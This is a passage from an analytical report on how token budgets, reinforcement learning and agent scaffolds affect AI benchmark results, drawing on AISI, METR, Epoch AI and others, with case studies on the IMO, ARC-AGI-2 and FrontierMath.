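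These curves can't go down, because a task that a model solves after 3 million tokens also counts as solved at every larger budget. The useful information is how much they rise and for which models. Older models gained relatively little from large budgets, often because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failed step. Models released in November 2025 kept improving up to larger budgets. On these tasks, the gap between small-budget and large-budget runs therefore grew as reasoning models got better, which is what one would expect under the displacement view.

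Some of the gain may come from the scaffold. AISI's agents used a tool that compressed the history of a long run to fit within the amount of text a model can read at once. AISI compared models using the same type of scaffold, so the difference between older and newer models probably comes mostly from the models. But AISI acknowledges that it can't tell exactly how much the models and the scaffold each contributed.

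Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* combined these results with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For each task, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer also needed more tokens. The fitted exponent was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise faster than the fitted curve, so they are only a loose guide.

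One of AISI's simulated network exercises would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty separate runs of a million tokens each would presumably have failed too, because none could have reached the last step. Users can often choose between longer reasoning and more attempts on a short question, but when a task requires a minimum number of tokens, more attempts don't help until each one is long enough to finish it.

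A small token budget can therefore make a model look much less capable than it is. AISI estimated the *80% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has few tasks that long. In May 2026, AISI had written that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It also found that performance on its longer exercises would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

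Larger token budgets also help outside security, though not on every task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. It had earlier noted METR results suggesting that gains at very large budgets might not hold for all software tasks.

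One of these tests is still cheap to run with a large token budget, compared with paying an expert. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But evaluators have to run many tasks several times each, which makes the total expensive and gives them a reason to set limits too low to show what a model can do.

### Ord's argument about longer reasoning

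Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by making long reasoning worthwhile. Epoch AI had used data on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attribute gains roughly equally to training and longer reasoning. Ord reused that data but corrected for the extra text that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote even with long reasoning off.

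He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same answer length. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts, extended it down to the length of the older model's answers, and measured how far the older model fell below the line. He attributed that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
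|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The equal-length figures depend on extending the line beyond the shortest answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave. On the practice exam, the line runs close to 0%, where it can't stay straight because scores can't go any lower. Ord says a curve would reduce the share from length there but still leave it well above the share from training. He also kept Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

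The gain needs both training and longer reasoning, so how it is split between them depends on which is added first. The last column therefore doesn't show the share that users could have had without training. On MATH, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long as its predecessor's, and Ord himself credits reinforcement learning with making that possible. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been forced to write 30 times as much, it might have gained very little, and adding the training afterwards would then have produced nearly the whole improvement.

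In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord went on to compare increasing compute per answer with increasing compute for reinforcement learning, starting from a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that training compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in compute per answer. His rounded readings of the chart give a figure nearer 4,000, but o1's and o3's training curves together support the larger one, because a 10,000-fold increase in training compute took accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

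Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first, because it started from a small base. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a model's total training compute by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the original text training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects future gains from this kind of training to rely mostly on longer reasoning, which takes extra compute every time a user asks a question.

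A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of Ord's essay, objected that training also raises the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. The commenter argued that an older model given 100 times as much compute per answer wouldn't match a newer model given the same amount. Ord agreed that training makes more reasoning useful, but said his point was that people also have to pay for the reasoning. The objection is a reason to doubt that extra reasoning alone could replace training when problems are hardest.

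Longer answers may explain part of the poor return on training, according to another exchange in that discussion. A model's answers get longer as it trains, so each training step takes more compute. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. On a logarithmic chart, this would halve the slope. A developer who kept answers short during training might avoid some of the loss, so the 10,000-fold figure needn't always hold for reinforcement learning.

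In a longer reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that using more compute per answer is often the cheaper option when a model can solve a task at all, and that much of the benefit of training comes through longer outputs. But it considered the evidence on training costs limited because Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers. In one published comparison at a much smaller scale, a different training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

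Epoch AI also argued that high costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

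This addresses Ord's worry about the cost of AI in general better than it addresses how much a fixed model can still gain. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini have different weights, and much of the saving came from training a model that needs fewer tokens. Someone who wants more from o4-mini itself benefits only from cheaper hardware and more efficient ways of running the model, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how fast those alone lower the cost.

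## What agent scaffolds still add on software tasks

A model can use millions of tokens on a software task only if a scaffold keeps the work going. The model can write a command to run a test, but the scaffold has to run the command, return the result to the model and prompt it for the next step. People usually call a model working inside a scaffold an agent.

### A plain loop and a more elaborate one

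The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for "reason and act":

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of its tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes some reasoning and one action, for example a command that lists the files in a project.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the history.
4. The model reads the history and picks its next action, and this continues until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens.

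METR also uses its own scaffold, Triframe, which does more work before each action by running best-of-n with a model as the checker. One call to the model gives advice on strategy. Several parallel calls then propose actions, further parallel calls rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

Errors compound across steps, so making each step slightly more accurate can substantially increase the share of tasks an agent finishes. If any single error ruins a 50-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% increases that share from 36% to 61%. The effect is usually smaller in practice because agents can often notice and repair their mistakes. Rating actions helps only if the model can tell good ones from bad ones.

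A scaffold also has to manage the history of the run. In a plain loop, the model rereads the whole history at each step, so the number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over 50 steps and about 10 million over 100. Some scaffolds replace old history with a summary. Others give part of the work to a *subagent*, a separate run that has its own short history and returns only its findings.

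The best-known commercial scaffolds for programming are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex is similar to ReAct but has a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code is a loop that can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

### Early tests with GPT-4 and o1-preview

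METR (2024) compared the gains from better scaffolds with the gains from training on 195 tasks, from repairing a broken server to answering hard science questions with web access. With the same simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, removing about 11% of the errors, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

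OpenAI's training had therefore added about three times as much as METR's scaffolds. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's performance dramatically once the developer has trained the model competently for this kind of work. But METR had left out many obvious techniques for improving the agent. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may be too low. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold could lower a score.

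Six months later, the scaffold made much more difference to o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR had from 3 to 9 September 2024 to test the model. In METR's simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It wrote sensible plans and good code in one go, but struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong.

METR therefore adapted the scaffold to these strengths. In the new version, o1-preview advised other models, and the program chose among several options at each step. The resulting agent roughly matched the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, in METR's ordinary scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

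This is probably because OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason but, as it says in the same document, had not trained it to run code or edit files. Reasoning training had made "think step by step" unnecessary, but the model still needed help with those actions, as the displacement view predicts. The models that o1-preview was advising also contributed to the improved score. METR thought even this score understated what o1-preview could do, because only a small share of the remaining failures seemed to come from fundamental limits of the model.

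### The shrinking gap on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a report, changes the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that software developers checked by hand.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the strongest model of the day in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold from outside developers, tracking both on SWE-bench over time. The difference was largest in late 2024, when AISI says scaffolds gave an "almost 40% increase in average success rate".

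That phrase could mean 40 percentage points or a 40% relative increase. From a starting score of 40%, the first would give 80% and the second 56%. Other results from the period don't show which is meant. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. That rise of 29 points, or 88% in relative terms, fits neither reading well.

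The gap was large on either reading. AISI adds that a new model in a minimal scaffold had historically performed worse than the best agent built on the previous generation of models. On this kind of problem, then, a good scaffold improved results more than moving to the next model did.

AISI's latest results showed the two kinds of agent converging, but AISI doubted that scaffolds were losing their value. One possible cause of the convergence is saturation, the same ceiling problem as before. Another is that a scaffold suited to a new model may take months to build, while anyone can run the model in a plain loop on the day of its release, so the most recent gap will tend to look too small.

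The benchmark has since become almost saturated. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both above 96%. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, which the SWE-bench team built to compare models on equal terms. It gives the model a simple ReAct loop and a command line as its only tool. The table also includes two older results, one of them for Claude 3.7, which Future AGI, a software vendor, attributes to a June 2025 review by Epoch AI.

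| Model | Simpler set-up | More elaborate set-up | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62.2% | 29.2 | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | not reported | at most 3.0 | unknown |

The gain fell from the first model to the second, both in points and in errors removed, so the ceiling alone doesn't explain the decline. But different groups produced the rows using different set-ups, and the "simpler" set-up for Claude 3.7 may already have included much of what helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

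The 97% is also poor evidence that training absorbed what scaffolds used to do. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and it earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors. If no model could pass those problems, scores would stop at 90% to 95%, so models that score 96% or 97% must be passing some of them, either by guessing what a faulty test requires or because they saw the real fix in training. Epoch AI rates the risk of such contamination as high because the problems and their solutions are public, and a model that has memorized a fix has little need for a scaffold to help find it.

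Scaffolds still affected scores on this benchmark in early 2026. On 12 February, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, the environments where the code runs, and its token limits, then retested key models and found that their scores rose "significantly". Epoch AI changed all three at once, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown. But the models were the same, so anyone relying on the old scores would have underestimated them.

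A useful addition can be as small as one line, such as the instruction in Epoch AI's prompt not to modify the tests. Without it, a model might rename a function throughout a project, update the tests to match, and fail because the grader runs the original tests, which look for the old name. The code would be fine, but the model would have lacked information about the grading, much as a model in a company's accounting system might lack information about refunds.

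Passing the tests is also an easier standard than the one programmers apply to each other's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) replaced the automatic grader with review by project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed. METR warns that a simple reading of the scores can exaggerate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". A scaffold that made code tidier or more consistent with a project's conventions might therefore help maintainers without raising the score.

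### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon without relying on SWE-bench. This measure is like AISI's 80% time horizon, but for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of these estimates use the ReAct or Triframe scaffolds, and critics have suspected that commercial scaffolds would do much better because companies have put so much work into them.

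In late 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold and below one hour in Codex. A simple scaffold that automatically compressed its history also seemed to do worse than the usual one. METR couldn't run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there was no sign that the usual scaffold greatly understated the model's ability. METR suspected that Codex suits a slightly different way of working from the one METR's tasks require.

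METR also relied on OpenAI's statement that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently.

In February 2026, METR compared scaffolds more carefully on its newer set of tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of *bootstrap samples*, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

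A bootstrap sample imitates repeating the experiment with a different selection of tasks. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both time horizons. It repeats this many times and counts how often each scaffold comes out ahead. A result of 50.7% is about what a coin toss would give. The 14.5% means that Triframe was ahead in about 85% of the samples. That evidence leans towards Triframe, but the usual standard for statistical significance is about 97.5%.

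These percentages show how often a scaffold wins, but not by how much. The comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage, because time horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds removes only some of this uncertainty. The result is good evidence against Claude Code or Codex multiplying the horizon several times over, but weak evidence against a gain of, say, 20%.

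METR also checked whether the commercial scaffolds had run out of tokens. The original limits were 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR plotted each agent's estimated time horizon at every smaller limit, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR reran that agent with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate of its time horizon barely changed.

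Some failures came from the scaffolds themselves. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more, as if a user were there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries in a script that never printed the results. Programmers mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and would catch such mistakes, but METR's agents work alone.

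METR acknowledges that its versions of the two products were "rough around the edges" and that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, might also have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5 did, though METR doubts it would have doubled the horizon.

All four scaffolds are competent, so the result is little evidence of how much a bad scaffold can hurt a model's performance, or how much one that nobody has built yet might help. It also doesn't show that the gap closed recently, since METR saw no major improvement from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, only months after AISI's peak. METR and AISI may disagree partly because AISI took the best of many outside scaffolds, while METR tested one product per model.

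### Changing only the scaffold

Other comparisons from 2026 found larger effects. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds and planned the analysis in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require steps such as searching the web and reading files, so the results are only indirect evidence about software tasks. One scaffold was ReAct, one had a planner, an actor and a rater and was loosely based on Triframe, and one wrote a complete plan before carrying it out.

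The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffolds. It leaves out attempts affected by a bug in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Easier questions (Level 1) | Harder questions (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
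| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, cutting its errors by about 64%. If the faulty attempts count as wrong answers, the gap between its best and worst scaffolds shrinks from 28 points to 14.

These figures probably overstate what a better loop adds to a reasoning model. Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off to control costs, so the planning stage may have supplied thinking that the model would normally do itself. The tools also differed, since the ReAct agent used a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus 4.7 by similar amounts across both levels combined, so their shared tools may explain much of their lead over ReAct.

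The elaborate scaffolds did seem to waste less effort. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater scaffold and 6.4 for the plan-first scaffold. When a tool call failed, ReAct agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two, respectively. Starace suggests that a rater may catch an error and redirect the work, or that a written plan may still be usable after one failed step, but didn't test either explanation.

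Differences in accuracy are mostly smaller on coding tasks. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds. On 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points (at most four tasks), but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

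Under a tight limit, such a difference in token use can look like a difference in ability. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the same model would pass a task in a scaffold that needs 1 million and fail it in one that needs 40 million.

Companies that sell agents have reported bigger gains in accuracy. According to the blog post *The model doesn't matter, the harness does* ("harness" means scaffold), LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, which removed 29% of the errors. It did this by improving how the agent divided up tasks and used tools. However, LangChain was improving its own product, and some of the gain may not carry over to tasks outside the benchmark.

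A post from MPT Solutions compares scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 50.2% in Cursor, a commercial code editor. Future AGI points out that the two scores come from different evaluators. Scale AI measured the lower one. The higher one comes from Augment Code, which sells a competing agent and ranked its own product first. Some of the 4.3-point difference may therefore reflect how each company ran the test.

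*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that tests many of them in more than one scaffold. The benchmarks cover software, web browsing and scientific work. Cost and choice of benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold as a further factor improved the fit more than adding the model did.

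This doesn't mean that a better scaffold would help more than a better model. The calculation depends on which scaffolds and models are on the leaderboard, and a few poor scaffolds would make the choice of scaffold look more important. Most of the comparisons also use the same baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model has to take every action by writing Python code. Most of the specialised scaffolds beat it on accuracy, but some do so only by using many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are becoming more or less important.

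Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code. But METR saw no such advantage on its own tasks. The benefit of a commercial scaffold evidently depends on the task, so an average over many tasks could hide a large gain on one kind of task.

### Whether weaker models gain more

If training gradually absorbs what scaffolds do, stronger models should gain less from them, as Starace predicted. Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 3 for Opus, the largest. But Opus had the widest gap on the harder questions. A strong model may not need help with easy questions but still benefit from structure when the work is long. However, GPT-5.5 gained little at either level, so the developer seemed to matter more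 than the model's strength.

A weak model may also be unable to use an elaborate scaffold. On the easier questions, Haiku's accuracy fell to 22.6% in the plan-first scaffold, well below its results in the other two. The scaffold that METR built for o1-preview did little to help other models, and METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. In the leaderboard data, any two models had only about a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold on GAIA changed.

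Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. That would have caught the problem with o1-preview. But the winning scaffold, like a prompt chosen as the best of many, then needs another test on new tasks.

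## Human-level scores first reached with a scaffold, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and September 2026, reasoning models with scaffolds achieved record scores on a mathematics olympiad, two kinds of puzzle and a set of research-level maths problems. Some of these results were post-release crossings in the strict sense, meaning that a single released model passed a human score. Others do not meet this definition because the benchmark had no human score to pass or the scaffold combined several models.

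### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a competition for school students, who write full proofs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth 7 points, and about one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In 2025, gold required 35 of the 42 points, equivalent to five complete solutions.

Reasoning models did badly on these problems at first. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising one for human graders to mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, all too low for a bronze medal. A single attempt, without this best-of-32 selection, would probably have scored even lower.

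Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same three models in a scaffold that works like this:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions that put rigour ahead of finding the answer.
2. The model reviews its solution and tries to improve it.
3. A separate call to the same model acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification.
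4. The model can check this list and remove false alarms.
5. The model revises the proof, which goes back to the verifier.
6. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious problems keep appearing.

The scaffold had no web search, code or other tools, so it mainly added more reasoning and checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for reasoning in one call, and it almost always used all of them in the first step without finishing the problem. The second step gave it another 32,768 tokens to continue.

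Five checks are much stricter than one. If the verifier misses a fatal error 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a wrong proof passes all five checks only 0.03% of the time. But a verifier that wrongly rejects sound proofs 10% of the time would pass a sound proof five times in a row only 59% of the time, so the scaffold may need several runs. The mistakes are probably not independent, because the same model could overlook the same error every time.

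Huang and Yang reported correct solutions to five of the six problems with each of the three models. All three failed on Problem 6, where Gemini's proof relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie. The paper gives the accuracy as about 85.7%, which would be 36 of 42 points. Five full solutions earn 35, so the extra point is presumably partial credit on Problem 6. Huang and Yang published the full proofs as evidence, rather than marks from the competition's graders.

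In the earliest version, Huang and Yang told Gemini to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2, so it solved only three problems without hints. A later version solved both problems without the hints, using the same code but more computation. Huang and Yang conclude that the hints only saved effort. But choosing a useful hint requires some idea of what the solution looks like, so only the hint-free version counts as reaching a human-level score.

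Better evidence came from a second competition, where an outside group tested the finished scaffold on new problems. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after they released it. The scaffolded model scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, so the scaffold recovered 87% of the points that Gemini lost without it. But Gemini alone would still have placed 92nd, ahead of more than three-quarters of the contestants, so the scaffold was needed only to reach the top places.

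The first version of the scaffold appeared within days of gold-level results from systems that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not yet released. The scaffold was ahead of the models available to the public but had no real lead over those private systems. GPT-5, released about three weeks after the competition, still scored only 38.1% without the scaffold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 both crossed the human-level threshold after release, since they were available before the competition and their weights did not change. The cost is unclear because Huang and Yang report no price and ran the procedure as many times as each problem needed.

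### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the puzzles on more than 400 people. The average test-taker scored 60%, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the human panel as a whole scores 100%. In this section, "human-level" refers to the 60% average.

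The foundation publishes 120 of the evaluation puzzles and verifies scores on another 120 that it holds back, called the semi-private set. This matters because a model may have seen the public puzzles in training.

Poetiq, a start-up, built a scaffold in which the model writes a program to solve each puzzle. The scaffold runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors, then combines several independent runs. This suits ARC-AGI-2 because the example pairs work as tests. If a program can't turn the example inputs into the example outputs, its rule is wrong, though a program that passes may still be wrong because several rules can fit the same few examples. The foundation calls this kind of method a refinement loop, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes its emergence as the defining theme of the year.

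In November 2025, Poetiq announced that its system using Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 had passed the human average on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize verified a lower score, 54%, for Poetiq's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the same model's default score as 31%, so the scaffold removed a third of the errors. It easily beat the best plain commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, but did not reach 60%.

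The scaffold's lead was short. ARC Prize reported its 54% score on 5 December, and GPT-5.2 was available by the middle of the month. GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's high-compute mode, scored 54.2% on the semi-private set for about half the cost.

Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its own scaffold and reported 75% on the public set for less than $8 per puzzle, The Decoder noted on 25 December. Without the scaffold, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 52.9% on the semi-private set, whose puzzles are harder to memorise. The two scores come from different puzzles, so the gap between them doesn't measure the scaffold's effect exactly. But the scaffolded score would have to drop 15 points on the semi-private set to fall to the human average. GPT-5.2 with the scaffold therefore probably did pass that average within weeks of the model's release, though the evidence is Poetiq's own figure.

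#### Land's system of 29 attempts

Johan Land, an independent researcher, achieved the first verified score above 60%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts use the grids as text, some use a picture of them, and others involve writing code. The system stops early if the first attempts agree.

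Three more calls to GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each judge is given the reasoning from all the attempts in one long prompt and picks the two answers it rates most likely to be right. Its first choice gets 2 points and its second gets 1, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

Land used judges rather than a vote because most attempts at the hardest puzzles contain the same mistake. The judges accounted for 13% of the cost, and on the public set they got 7 more of the 167 test grids right than a majority vote did. That gain is only about 4 percentage points, so most of the system's lead over a single model probably came from the number and variety of the attempts.

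Detailed prompts made the results worse. Land found that prescribing a way of reasoning, or asking the model to refine an earlier answer, produced attempts that were too similar. The grid format mattered more, since a poor choice lowered performance by around 10% compared with the best of nine formats. Poetiq had succeeded with repeated refinement, so the harm from refining may depend on whether the model gets useful feedback from running code.

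Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and the foundation announced the result on 3 February 2026. The system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per puzzle, compared with 76.1% at $19.69 when Land ran it on the public set. It might have scored higher with tools, but OpenAI's privacy mode disabled them in the verified run, so the model couldn't test and revise its code. On the public run, 84% of calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and Land suspects that retries roughly doubled the cost of the verified run.

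Land compares the 72.9% with "the best standalone frontier models", GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%. But his own leaderboard table shows that the 54.0% is Poetiq's scaffolded result. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31%.

Land's result isn't strictly a crossing for any one model, because the system combined three. But GPT-5.2 made 21 of the 29 attempts and all the judgements, while Gemini 3 made seven attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 made one.

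Ordinary models caught up almost immediately. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month as the announcement, and IntuitionLabs, a secondary source, gives its score as 69% to 75%. It also lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026 and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. An earlier preview of Deep Think had scored 45.1%, at $77.16 per puzzle. Deep Think and the Pro models run parallel attempts, so their scores include some of the benefit that Land's scaffold had supplied from outside the model. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% at its highest reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

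Some of this later progress may have come from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that frontier models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. If so, later default scores could overstate how much general reasoning had improved.

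### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath originally consisted of 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. There is no average human score to compare with a model's, and few mathematicians could attempt problems from so many specialised fields. Even a record score therefore can't count as a post-release crossing.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one agent coordinates a project and divides it among others, each with its own line of work. These agents can search the literature, write and run code, or use Gemini Deep Think to look for a proof. Reviewer agents check for mistakes, and all the agents share files, so they can use each other's programs. The system uses commercially available models without any special training.

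Its developers designed it to work with a mathematician who answers questions and changes direction along the way. For the benchmark, they removed the opening conversation, made solving the problem its only goal, and required an answer within 48 hours. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers never saw them.

The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, excluding two public samples. Its main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19% by default, so the scaffold removed about 36% of the errors. The system also solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but failed on two that others had solved.

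Not all of this gain came from better organisation. Epoch AI's usual scaffold provides Python and limits tokens, while the co-mathematician had no token limit and could consult Deep Think, a stronger mode than its main model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the co-mathematician probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch AI had tested before. They give no price, but say the number of model and tool calls in one attempt is comparable to that in a long session of AI-assisted programming.

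On its developers' own set of 100 research-level problems, the co-mathematician also beat a single call to Deep Think, so access to that mode doesn't fully explain its results. A problem about tilings shows what the scaffold contributed. The co-mathematician turned it into a logic puzzle that an existing program could solve, which involved writing and testing a lot of code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both tried a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder.

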